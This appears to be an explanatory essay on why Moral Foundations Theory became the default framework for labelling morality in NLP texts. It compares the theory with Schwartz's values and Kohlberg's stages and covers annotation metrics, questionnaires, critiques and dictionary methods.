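# Moral Foundations Theory as the default framework in language research on morality, compared with Schwartz's values and Kohlberg's stages

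## Labelling texts for morality: the task and the three theories

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language. Some NLP researchers study which moral views people express in tweets, speeches and news articles, how those views differ between groups and, more recently, which moral views appear in language models' answers to moral questions. To count these views across thousands of texts, researchers need a fixed set of labels, and most borrow one from psychology.

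Natural language processing (NLP) researchers who label texts for morality borrow most often from Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), which sorts moral judgments by the concerns behind them, such as care, fairness and respect for authority. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveys 92 papers on morality in NLP, of which 49 build on MFT, six use Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, and one uses Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. *A Survey on Modelling Morality for Text Analysis* (Reinig, Becker and colleagues, 2024) counts 84 MFT papers out of 116. Reinig and colleagues argue that the way researchers turn morality into labels affects everything that follows, from the labelled data and the models trained on it to the conclusions people draw.

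### One tweet and its labels

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus is a collection of 35,108 tweets on seven topics. According to Ren, Mitchell and Roughan's *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), 23 trained annotators labelled each tweet with the moral foundations they saw in it, or as "non-moral" if they saw none. In one tweet, the writer denies that America has a police problem and continues, "We have a Parenting Problem. Teach your kids to OBEY THE LAW."

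*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes this tweet as an example that human annotators and a language model both labelled "authority". Chen and colleagues gave the model the names of the five foundations and told it to write 1 for each foundation the text involves and 0 for each one it does not. Any number of the foundations can be marked 1.

Computer scientists call this multi-label classification. In multiclass classification, the tool must pick exactly one label for every text. Chen and colleagues include worked examples in some versions of their prompt, and these have between zero and three labels. A comment that people have overreacted to a disease gets no label. A comment on whether voters for France's National Front are evil gets one, purity, and a tweet about people dying without justification gets two, care and fairness. A sentence from a news story about a lawsuit over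 broken promises to revive some neighbourhoods gets fairness, loyalty and authority. The reason given for authority is that it sustains the law. But a sentence that only mentions a lawsuit may not express any concern about authority, and doubts of this kind come up constantly in labelling work.

Allowing several labels per text makes sense because moral concerns tend to occur together. In three large collections labelled with MFT, Chen and colleagues found that every pair of foundations occurred together more often than by chance, though the correlations were modest (the highest was 0.24, between purity and loyalty).

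Researchers also vary the set of labels. Some only ask whether a text is moral or not. Others split each foundation into a virtue and a vice, which turns five labels into ten. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) labelled 16,123 Reddit comments and added a label for "thin morality", meaning moral judgment that points to no particular foundation, such as "John is a good man". "Yes I think that's correct" counts as non-moral, since the speaker is only agreeing with someone.

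### Concerns, goals and reasons

An annotator using MFT labels the concerns that a moral judgment appeals to, without deciding whether the judgment is right. According to the theory, such judgments usually begin as quick feelings of approval or disapproval, which arise from a few basic concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). A condemnation of cruelty to animals is labelled care, and advice that parents should teach obedience is labelled authority.

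In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. He lists ten, including security, achievement, tradition, benevolence and hedonism. People everywhere recognise all ten but rank them differently, so the task is to find out which goals a person puts first. The ranking matters most when goals conflict, as when pursuing personal success gets in the way of helping a friend. Schwartz (2022) adds that people rarely notice their values until they have to choose between them. Several of the ten, such as hedonism and stimulation, are not moral in the everyday sense.

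Kohlberg cared about the form of a person's justification. He interviewed people about moral dilemmas, and Crain (1985) stresses in *Theories of Development* that he was mainly interested in the reasoning behind their answers. Two people might both say that promises should be kept, the first because they fear punishment for breaking one and the second because they think no society could work if promises meant nothing. Kohlberg would place them at different stages of his six-stage sequence.

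The three theories are awkward to compare on short texts. Moral Foundations Theory deals with moral concerns, which a single sentence can express, whereas Schwartz's theory deals with how a person ranks values and Kohlberg's with how an argument justifies a judgement. NLP researchers who use Schwartz's values usually label only whether a text appeals to a value, which is less than the theory describes. Chen and colleagues give the example of an argument that women make better managers because they manage their time well. Both the annotators and the model labelled it "achievement". That label shows what the argument is about, but it is little evidence of whether its author ranks achievement above benevolence.

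### Framework, instrument and conclusion

Two studies can share a theory and still measure different things, so it helps to distinguish a study's framework, instrument and conclusion. The framework is the theory whose categories the study uses as labels. The instrument is the tool that assigns those labels: a questionnaire, a word list, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model with a prompt. The conclusion is what the researcher infers from the results, for instance that conservatives write about authority more than liberals do.

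Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge everyone who evaluates AI systems to make a similar separation. They adapt a four-level scheme from the social sciences: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments, and the measurements those instruments produce. For the tweet, morality is the background concept, and MFT's list of foundations partly defines it. The prompt is part of the instrument, and the five digits are the measurement. Separating the levels lets people debate whether the definition is good without also debating whether the instrument works, and vice versa.

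Several people label each text, and the rule for combining their answers can change the result even when the theory, the text and the annotators stay the same. Trager and colleagues count a label if at least half of a comment's annotators chose it. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) uses a looser rule for Mformer, a set of classifiers for the five foundations. It counts a label if even one annotator chose it, on the grounds that the task is subjective and depends on intuition. If one annotator out of three marks a comment for purity, the comment gets that label under the second rule but not under the first.

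Word lists have a different problem, which is that they ignore context. The coding manual that Trager and colleagues gave their annotators includes "fairly" among the words that can signal a concern with equality, but warns about phrases like "fairly universal protocol", where the word has no moral meaning. A human annotator will see this at once, but a program that only counts words will still count "fairly" as moral language.

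The scores alone can't show why a word list gives a disappointing result, so it is easy to blame the wrong cause. Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek built the first MFT word list to compare sermons from liberal and conservative American churches, and the scores mostly matched the theory's predictions. They also tried the list on speeches from Republican and Democratic conventions but, as Reinig and colleagues recount, could not extract distinctive moral values from them. Politicians of both parties may appeal to the same concerns when they address the nation, the theory may fit churchgoers better than politicians, or the list may have been too crude for the speeches.

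### What people write and what models say

Researchers use moral labels for two purposes. The older and more common one is to measure what people write. In the survey by Reinig and colleagues, 87 papers study the values, stances or moral framing of a person or group, in material such as vaccination campaigns and debates about abortion. The other purpose is to examine AI systems, which 30 papers do (a paper can do both). *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), an example of the second kind, describes two instruments that psychologists wrote for human respondents. They use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to ask people how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments, and the Moral Foundations Vignettes to ask how bad a particular violation is. Other researchers have given such questionnaires to language models and scored the answers.

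A language model can appear in either kind of study. Chen and colleagues use a model as an instrument when they prompt it to label tweets, whereas researchers who give a model a questionnaire are studying the model itself. A model's accuracy at spotting appeals to authority does not show that it respects authority.

In both kinds of study, MFT tends to be the default, the theory researchers use unless they have a reason to choose another. They sometimes give reasons for preferring MFT or an alternative. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) favours MFT because it is explicitly a theory of moral intuition, while Schwartz's values mostly describe broad life goals and reach beyond morality. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) finds Schwartz's theory especially attractive for NLP because it offers finer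 categories and an account of which values conflict. These arguments are compatible, since a study of moral outrage and a study of what people want from life may well need different labels.

### Scoring tools and comparing annotators

To test a tool, researchers compare its labels with those of human annotators. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the tool's positive labels that the annotators also gave) and recall (the share of the annotators' positive labels that the tool found). It runs from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so excellent precision cannot make up for poor recall. Trager and colleagues trained a classifier on Reddit comments and tested it on tweets. Its precision on the fairness label was 0.76 but its recall was 0.23, which gave an F1 of 0.35, compared with a simple average of about 0.50.

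Accuracy would be misleading here because most moral labels are rare. In the Reddit collection, 323 of the 16,123 comments (2%) carry the purity label. A tool that never assigned that label would be right 98% of the time but would find none of the 323 comments, so its F1 would be zero. Ren and colleagues report F1 for the same reason, since each foundation appears in only about 9% to 20% of the Twitter annotations.

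Rare labels also complicate the question of how well annotators agree with one another. Two people who label almost everything "non-moral" will agree most of the time even if they hardly read the texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each call 8% of texts moral, about as common as the equality label on Reddit, and agree on 90% of texts. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would both say "moral" on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of the texts and both say "not moral" on 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.853, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or roughly 0.32. If each had called half the texts moral, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

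The low figure may look harsh until one sees what these numbers imply for a hundred texts:

| | Second annotator: moral | Second annotator: not moral |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: moral** | 3 | 5 |
| **First annotator: not moral** | 5 | 87 |

The two annotators agreed on only three of the 13 texts in which at least one of them found moral content. Nearly all of the 90% agreement comes from texts that neither of them marked.

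There is some dispute over whether kappa is too strict in such cases. Trager and colleagues note that a label's rarity heavily influences kappa, and they also report PABAK, an adjusted version that compensates for rarity. Most of their kappas are low, while the adjusted figures are medium to high. For the two imaginary annotators, PABAK would be 0.80. It counts the 87 texts that both left unmarked as full agreement, which seems reasonable if the aim is to describe the whole collection. Kappa is the better warning for a researcher who wants to find the moral texts. If we treat the first annotator as correct and score the second as we would a tool, her precision, recall and F1 are all 0.375. So a low F1 for a machine may partly reflect low agreement among the human annotators.

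This form of kappa works for two annotators. Fleiss's kappa works for larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels. Ren and colleagues needed alpha because each annotator had labelled only about a seventh of the tweets on average, and some pairs of annotators had no tweets in common. On all these measures, a score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, but Reinig and colleagues warn against comparing scores across projects that use different measures and different sets of labels.

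## Moral Foundations Theory: what it claims and what its critics dispute

The labels care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity come from Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), which is about where moral judgments start. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually judge first and construct their reasons afterwards. The paper left open what sets off these quick judgments, so Haidt looked for an answer with Craig Joseph, who was studying how ideas of virtue differ between cultures. They read work by anthropologists, evolutionary theorists and Schwartz, and picked out five concerns that recurred in moral codes around the world and that evolutionary theory could already explain. Haidt's website lists their 2004 paper as his first statement of MFT.

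### Four claims about moral judgment

In *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), Graham, Haidt and colleagues summarize the theory in four claims and accept that it would have to be abandoned if psychologists disproved any of them.

Graham and colleagues begin with nativism, the view that everyone starts life with a "first draft" of morality. By "innate" they mean organised in advance of experience, which leaves plenty of room for later change. They illustrate this with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. After watching a video just once of an adult reacting with fear to a plastic snake, the monkeys feared it too. A video of an adult reacting with fear to plastic flowers had no such effect. The monkeys had evidently evolved to learn one fear more easily than the other. Graham and colleagues suspect that children have likewise evolved to learn revenge more easily than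 love of their enemies.

Moral Foundations Theory holds that culture shapes how an innate readiness to learn about authority develops, so two girls who begin with the same readiness can grow up to respond to rank differently. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows often to elders, guests and gods, and by adulthood she does it automatically when she meets, say, a respected politician. A girl in a secular American household gets no such practice and may grow up with little feel for rank.

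The claim about intuition comes from Haidt's 2001 paper, which defines an intuition as a sudden feeling that something is good or bad, without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Haidt argues that people reason mostly when they have to justify themselves to others, and that they then defend a conclusion they already hold more than they look for the truth. The developmental psychologist Darcia Narvaez objects that moral skill, like other skills, often begins with deliberate thought and becomes automatic only with practice. Graham and colleagues concede that they have concentrated too much on the first reaction and too little on how people's judgment improves.

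Finally, the theory claims that morality has several sources. Haidt and Joseph compared the foundations to taste receptors, because all human tongues have the same five, yet cuisines differ. Graham and colleagues predicted that their list of five foundations would change. They are sure only that there is more than one, so they disagree with Kohlberg, who traced morality to justice alone.

Text researchers depend mostly on the theory's claim that there are several distinct moral concerns. To label a tweet "authority", they need that concern to be distinct from the other four, but the label would work just as well if people learned the concern entirely from their parents rather than being born with it.

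### The foundations and the criteria for adding one

According to the theory, each foundation evolved in response to a problem that our ancestors faced repeatedly. Things that did not exist then can also trigger it. For example, a vending machine that takes money without dispensing anything can provoke the anger that people feel towards cheats.

| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Example of a violation | Characteristic emotions |
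|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Someone kicks a dog for fun | Compassion, anger at the culprit |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way cooperation | A housemate eats everyone's food and never buys any | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | A soldier sells secrets to the enemy | Group pride, rage at traitors |
| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | A pupil insults a teacher in front of the class | Respect, fear |
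| Purity | Avoiding disease | A Brahmin son eats meat in the ten days after his father's death | Disgust |

The purity example comes from Richard Shweder's research in India. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) uses this research to show how far moral rules can vary. Few people in Western countries would see anything wrong in the son's meal.

Critics complained that the list was arbitrary, since Haidt and Joseph had drawn it from a handful of books and articles. Graham and colleagues answered with five criteria for a foundation:

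1. People condemn others for violating it even when the violation does not affect them.
2. Their reactions to violations are quick, automatic and emotional.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, although some cultures may suppress it.
4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, for instance from infants or other primates.
5. An evolutionary theory explains what advantage it gave.

A candidate must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list. In 2013 Graham and colleagues used fairness as their main example of a foundation that meets the criteria. People everywhere gossip about cheats and react to unfair offers within moments, and the biologist Robert Trivers had already explained the evolutionary advantage of returning favours and punishing those who don't. But the evidence for fairness in other primates was disputed. Purity does much worse on the fourth criterion.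 They knew of no evidence for it in infants or other primates, and they guessed that it had evolved in the past one or two hundred thousand years, perhaps along with religion. They kept it on the list anyway, so in practice they judged a candidate on the criteria as a whole and didn't require it to meet every one.

In 2007 the theory's founders offered $1,000 to anyone who could show that a foundation was missing or superfluous. Nobody won the full prize, but John Jost received $500 for proposing liberty. The best evidence for it came from libertarians, who score fairly low on all five foundations. Ravi Iyer and colleagues compared 11,994 libertarians with liberals and conservatives and added questions about economic and personal freedom, on which the libertarians scored highest. The standard questionnaire had no questions about the moral concern they held most strongly, so their low scores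 on it did not mean that they lacked moral concerns. Haidt suggested in 2012 that liberty should be a sixth foundation. But a later essay by Atari and Haidt for the UK World Values Survey, *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, still mentions liberty only as a domain they are exploring.

Fairness has changed more. In 2013 Graham and colleagues rejected equality as a separate foundation. They thought people want equal shares when everyone has contributed equally, which makes equality a special case of rewarding people in proportion to what they put in. Ten years later Atari and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). If two people earn £100 together and one does three quarters of the work, equality would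 mean £50 each, while proportionality would mean £75 and £25.

The main evidence for separating equality from proportionality is that people's scores on the two are only weakly related. Across 19 countries the correlation averaged 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In Belgium, knowing that someone wants equal incomes barely helps predict whether they think hard work should be rewarded. These weak correlations are hard to reconcile with the view that equality is just a special case of proportionality.

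### How the questionnaires measure endorsement

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 questions, six per foundation, in two parts. In the first part, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One consideration is whether some people were treated differently from others. In the second part, respondents rate how far they agree with statements. One purity statement is that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed.

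For the revised version, the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance ratings, which had made scores less consistent and confused some researchers. Respondents now rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). One proportionality statement reads, "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money."

The team started with 116 statements and cut them down using answers from 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then tested the remaining statements on 3,902 people in 19 other countries, including Argentina, Egypt, Japan, Nigeria, Russia and Saudi Arabia, with a little over 200 people in each. A last study, of 1,410 people in the United States, India and Canada, found that the new questionnaire predicted related attitudes better than the old one. The samples covered many countries but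 a narrower range of people within them. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers' caveat that all participants were educated enough to complete a survey online.

Both versions record what people endorse when asked, although the theory is about intuitions. Graham and colleagues reply that people are aware of their intuitions even if they cannot observe the processes behind them. They also admit that nobody can measure a foundation directly. When they say that someone "scored high on purity", they mean that the person's self-reported morality relies heavily on ideas of purity. The score does not show whether this reliance comes from nature or upbringing.

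### Liberals, conservatives and everyone else

MFT is best known for a finding about American politics. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, proposed as a first approximation that liberals value virtues based on two foundations, care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five. Fairness would then make up half of liberals' moral concerns and a fifth of conservatives'.

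*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) tested the idea in four studies, which used relevance ratings, agreement with moral statements, how much money people would want to break a taboo and, in the fourth study, word counts from sermons. Liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. The contrast was less sharp than the 2007 version suggests. Everyone rated care and fairness highly, liberals slightly more so, and support for loyalty, authority and purity rose steadily from the very liberal to the very conservative.

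Graham and colleagues also report how each foundation correlates with political views in twelve parts of the world. A positive number means that conservatives score higher:

| Foundation | United States (80,322 people) | Average of 12 regions | Weakest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.04 (Africa) |
| Fairness | −0.44 | −0.32 | −0.21 (South Asia) |
| Loyalty | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.28 (East Asia) |
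| Authority | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.37 (East Asia) |
| Purity | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 (East Asia) |

In the American sample, purity scores share about a third of their variation with political views, and care scores share about an eighth, as calculated by squaring the correlations. These shares are large for a questionnaire, but many individuals do not fit the pattern.

The direction is the same in every region, but the samples are weaker than they look in the table. The African sample had only 153 people, and as Atari and colleagues point out, participants in every region visited an academic website, YourMorals.org, and answered in English. People who do that in Lagos or Seoul may have more in common with American visitors to the site than with their neighbours.

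In 2021 Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues pooled the available studies in *Moral foundations and political orientation*. According to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, they found support for some basic differences between liberals and conservatives, but thought the differences were less clear-cut and less general across countries than earlier researchers had claimed. The results also depended on whether a study measured social or economic conservatism. Kivikangas and colleagues say their analysis was limited mainly by the validity of the measures and the similar origins of the samples, which were mostly American. The differences therefore hold up as a description of American politics and are a reasonable guess elsewhere.

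Even in the United States, many people don't fit on a single line from left to right. When Haidt and colleagues sorted about 21,000 Americans by their MFQ answers, they found four groups. Two of them, secular liberals and social conservatives, looked much as expected. A third group of 5,931 people, including most of the libertarians, scored low on every foundation. The remaining 6,397 people, whom the researchers called the religious left, scored fairly high on every foundation. They were the largest group, more than twice the size of the social conservatives.

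The link between a foundation and a political issue can also be surprising. Spassena Koleva and colleagues used MFQ scores to predict the views of 24,739 people on 20 disputed issues. Loyalty predicted support for protecting the flag, as expected, but purity predicted it better. Purity was also the best predictor of opposition to abortion and euthanasia, whereas care best predicted opposition to the death penalty, though people appeal to the sanctity of life in all three debates. These results are a reason for caution when assigning a moral label to a text based on its topic.

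Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality also changes how it relates to politics. Iyer had pointed out in 2009 that the fairness questions were mostly about equality. In the 19-country study, Atari and colleagues found that people who scored one point higher on equality were on average 0.57 points further left on a ten-point scale, with the other foundations held constant, while those who scored one point higher on proportionality were 0.30 points further right. The earlier finding that liberals care more about fairness was therefore partly due to the questionnaire's focus on equality.

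It is also unclear how deep the political differences go. In experiments from 2010, Jesse Graham measured people's split-second reactions to words and pictures and found that liberals responded to loyalty, authority and purity more strongly than their stated opinions would suggest. Wright and Baril found that conservatives endorsed these three foundations less when tired or distracted, but two large studies failed to replicate this. If Graham is right, liberals and conservatives may differ less in their moral intuitions than in which of those intuitions they endorse.

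### Whether the structure holds across populations

Psychologists use factor analysis to check whether answers fall into the groups that a theory predicts. If loyalty is a single concern, people who agree with one loyalty statement should tend to agree with the others. To compare countries, researchers also need measurement invariance, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in each country. On the MFQ-2, Egyptians average 4.19 for purity and the Irish average 2.51. Without invariance, Egyptians could care more about purity, or the two groups could understand the statements differently.

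The original MFQ does badly on both counts. Five factors fitted the answers better than one or two in the first American samples, but Atari and colleagues report that the fit remained well below the usual thresholds in later studies. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) cites consistency scores as low as 0.24 for loyalty, where psychologists normally want at least 0.70. A 27-country study by Iurino and Saucier could not establish invariance for a 20-question short form. The Dutch study *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* explains that the foundations were too highly correlated in most of the countries for the data to support five separate factors.

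*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, by Doğruyol and colleagues, reports contrary evidence from a similar test of the short form in 30 societies. But they sorted the societies into two blocs, "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest. Atari and colleagues consider this method problematic, and it can hide differences between countries in the same bloc.

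The founders responded with the MFQ-2, which is a clear improvement. Answers within each foundation are consistent in all 19 countries, and five of the six foundations, all but purity, meet the standard for comparing national averages. The standard allows a quarter of the relevant quantities to differ between countries, and for purity nearly 40% of one set did. This is a problem because purity is also the foundation on which countries differ most according to their cultural distance from the United States.

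The six-part structure scores 0.979 on a common index of fit, where the maximum is 1, if each statement may relate to several foundations. If each must belong to only one, the score drops to 0.896, just below the 0.90 that Musa and colleagues treat as the lowest acceptable value. Some statements are more closely related to a foundation other than the intended one. For example, one about the loyalty of team-mates in sport is more closely related to authority than to loyalty.

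The division into individualizing and binding foundations generalizes even less well across countries. Atari and colleagues looked for clusters among the six foundations in each country and found two clusters only in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru, and in Peru equality clustered with purity. In the other 16 countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. They conclude that the division is not universal, so a combined "binding" score may mean little outside the English-speaking countries where researchers first found the division.

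None of this refutes MFT outright, because the theory predicts that cultures will revise an innate first draft of morality. Atari and colleagues read the differing structures as support for pluralism. But if any pattern of answers can be attributed to culture, no questionnaire result could show that the foundations do not exist.

### Harm as the only foundation

Kurt Gray and colleagues argue that people understand all immorality through harm. In their theory of dyadic morality, moral judgments fit a template in which someone acts intentionally and someone suffers. On this view, acts that MFT assigns to other foundations seem wrong because people perceive a victim. The writer Sam Harris similarly suggests that believers object to desecrating the Qur'an because they expect the act to harm them or their community, in this world or the next.

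Graham and colleagues agree that harm may be the most typical moral concern, but they think Gray can explain all moral judgments by harm only if "harm" comes to mean anything people consider bad. They cite three kinds of evidence against him. Disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, has made people's moral judgments harsher. People care much more about intention when judging an assault than when judging incest. Finally, people sometimes condemn a person's character over an act that hurts no one.

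The evidence about intention seems the strongest of the three, since a template built around an intentional agent should make intention matter everywhere. The argument from harmless acts is weaker because Gray's theory concerns perceived harm. Even if an experimenter writes a story in which incest hurts nobody, readers can still suspect that someone was hurt. To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure how much harm people see in an act separately from how wrong they find it. Annotators face the same difficulty with a comment that pornography damages the soul, which could count as purity, care or both.

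### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues accept that morality has several parts but object to how Haidt and Joseph chose them. Curry's group proposes Morality-as-Cooperation, which treats morality as a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They use game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, to identify these problems. The seven solutions are helping family, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. MFT has no separate foundation for family, bravery or property.

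Property shows how the derivation works. Suppose that two animals meet over a piece of food worth 2 points. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the food or suffering an injury that takes away 6 points, so a fight is worth (2 − 6) / 2 = −2 on average. Now suppose that everyone follows a rule to defend what they already hold and walk away from what someone else holds. The holder gets 2 and the newcomer 0, so an animal that is in each position half the time averages 1. An animal that always fights would get 2 as the holder but −2 as the newcomer, for an average of 0. It does worse than the animals that follow the rule, as it would whenever an injury takes away more points than the food is worth. Respect for possession can therefore last without police or courts, which gives Curry a reason to expect it in human morality before he has looked at any society.

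MFT's founders never claimed that their list was complete. Another of the 2007 prizes went to the anthropologist Polly Wiessner for proposing ownership, and Atari and Haidt say they are still studying property. They could also fit much of the rest of Curry's list into the existing foundations, since they trace care to the protection of one's own children and count self-sacrifice among the virtues of loyalty. But if one label covers both kindness to strangers and favouritism towards relatives, researchers cannot use it to distinguish a nurse caring for a patient from a minister giving her brother a job, as they could with Curry's categories. Curry's list, however, lacks purity and has no obvious place for the Brahmin son who eats meat too soon.

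## Why Moral Foundations Theory became the default in text research

Most researchers who label texts for morality still use the foundations of Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), although psychologists have found faults in the theory's questionnaires and proposed other lists of moral concerns. Many of these researchers' tools derive from one word list that Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published in 2009.

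### How large the lead is

In late January 2023, Vida and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology (the main archive of NLP papers), Google Scholar and the ACM Digital Library. Many of their search terms came from moral philosophy, such as "deontology", "utilitarianism" and "virtues". Others were more general, such as "moral value", but the list did not include "moral foundation". They looked at the first 100 results from each database and kept 155 papers after a first check of the abstracts. They then discarded 71 as irrelevant and added eight from reference lists, leaving 92.

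Of those 92 papers, 59 mention moral psychology. Forty-nine build on MFT, which is 53% of the 92 and 83% of the 59. Six build on Schwartz's values and one on Kohlberg's stages.

Reinig and colleagues searched 15 journals, conferences and databases for papers published through 2023. They began with 435 hits and ended with 116 papers. Of these, 84 (72%) use MFT and 25 use no specific theory. Schwartz's "human values" make up only 5.6% of the framework uses they counted, or about seven.

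Their search probably favoured MFT. They included "moral foundation" in the search terms for several databases and found some of the journals through the publications page of the theory's own website. They also left out the word "value" because it returned hundreds of thousands of hits, so they may have missed papers on Schwartz. But Vida and colleagues found MFT in more than half of their papers without searching for it by name, so MFT does lead, even if 72% is too high.

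Both counts stop in 2023, and more recent reviews describe the field without counting papers. In *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review the psychological testing of language models. They report a "large body of research" that applies MFT to the models' morality, with Kohlberg's theory among the alternatives. In their separate section on values, Schwartz's theory is the most widely used. MFT's lead therefore depends partly on whether researchers call their subject "morality" or "values", and a survey that searched equally for both words would probably find a smaller lead.

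### Counting moral words

Graham, Haidt and Nosek needed a way to measure moral language in sermons from Unitarian and Baptist churches. They picked words from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues, and sorted them by foundation and by whether they expressed a virtue or a vice. The resulting Moral Foundations Dictionary has 324 entries, about 32 per category. Some entries are word stems, so "loyal" also covers "loyalty".

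The score for a category is a percentage:

score = 100 × (words in the text that belong to the category) / (all words in the text)

A sermon of 2,500 words with 15 authority words scores 0.6 percent for authority. Anyone can check the calculation by hand, and it needs no training data. But the program counts "obey" the same way in "we must obey" and "we must never obey", and also when the preacher is quoting someone he disagrees with.

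The method is also crude for short texts. In a 20-word tweet, one match gives a score of 5 and no match gives 0. *How Polarized are Online Conversations about Childhood?* (2024) instead reports the share of tweets that contain a moral term, and adjusts for length because a longer tweet is more likely to contain one by chance.

The word list was easy to obtain. The theory's website offers it ready for use with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that many psychologists already used to analyse text. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, added the list to its automatic scoring and gave each article eleven moral scores (a virtue and a vice for each foundation, plus general morality), so researchers could study moral language in the news without running any software on the articles.

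### Comparing word vectors

A list of 324 entries misses most of the ways in which people express moral concerns. One solution is to measure how close a text is in meaning to the listed words. Computer scientists represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that they calculate from the contexts in which the word appears, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. They can then average the vectors of a foundation's words, do the same for the text, and compare the two averages using the cosine of the angle between them:

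cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so that only direction matters. For example, a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. If b is (4, −3) instead, the result is 0 and the vectors are unrelated. Real word vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

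In 2013, Sagi, Diermeier and Kaufmann studied American political speeches on abortion using semantic similarity to the dictionary's words. According to *Polarization and Morality* (2024), they found that Democrats were most concerned with fairness, while Republicans mainly referred to purity.

A text about a sergeant drilling his platoon can score high for authority by this method even if it contains no word from the list. The high score is useful if the text is about obedience, but misleading if it only describes army life. Opposites such as "obey" and "defy" are also hard to tell apart, because they appear in similar contexts and so tend to have similar vectors.

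### Larger dictionaries

Jeremy Frimer worked with Graham, Haidt and others to expand the list to 2,014 words, each in one category, in the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0 (2019). Provalis Research, which sells text analysis software, reports that they tested it on essays of about 100 words by more than 1,000 people from 58 countries, each essay on one of the ten virtues and vices. The new lists identified the intended topic better than the old ones. This was a fairly easy test, since someone asked to write about loyalty will probably use the word "loyal", while people arguing about a football transfer may care just as much about loyalty without naming it.

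The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) bases its word weights on crowd annotations instead of experts' word choices. Frederic Hopp and colleagues argued that the founders' hand-picked words might not be representative, and that ordinary readers' quick reactions were closer to what the theory means by intuition. They asked online workers to mark the passages in news articles that expressed a given foundation. A word's weight for that foundation depends on how often it appeared in the marked passages. If readers looking for care met "refugee" 200 times, 60 of them in passages they marked, a simple version of the method would give the word a weight of 0.30 for care. A word can have weights for several foundations, whereas in version 2.0 it belongs to only one.

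Hopp's team tested the eMFD by scoring partisan news. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary*, the far-right site Breitbart emphasised loyalty and authority, while the left-wing Huffington Post emphasised care and fairness. The new dictionary also predicted how often people shared articles on Facebook better than earlier ones did. Hopp and colleagues took the clearer contrast between partisan outlets as evidence that their dictionary was better. Reinig and colleagues object that this does not show that the dictionary measures what the questionnaire measures. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because researchers who choose the dictionary that best separates left from right in the way MFT predicts can't then use its scores as independent evidence for that prediction.

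A more direct test compares people's words with their own questionnaire answers. Brendan Kennedy and colleagues collected 107,798 Facebook status updates from 2,691 people who had also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. *MFTCXplain* (2025) reports that, in this study, the link between using the dictionary's words and holding the matching concern was inconsistent across foundations, so someone who often writes about authority may not value it especially highly.

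### Labelled collections and trained classifiers

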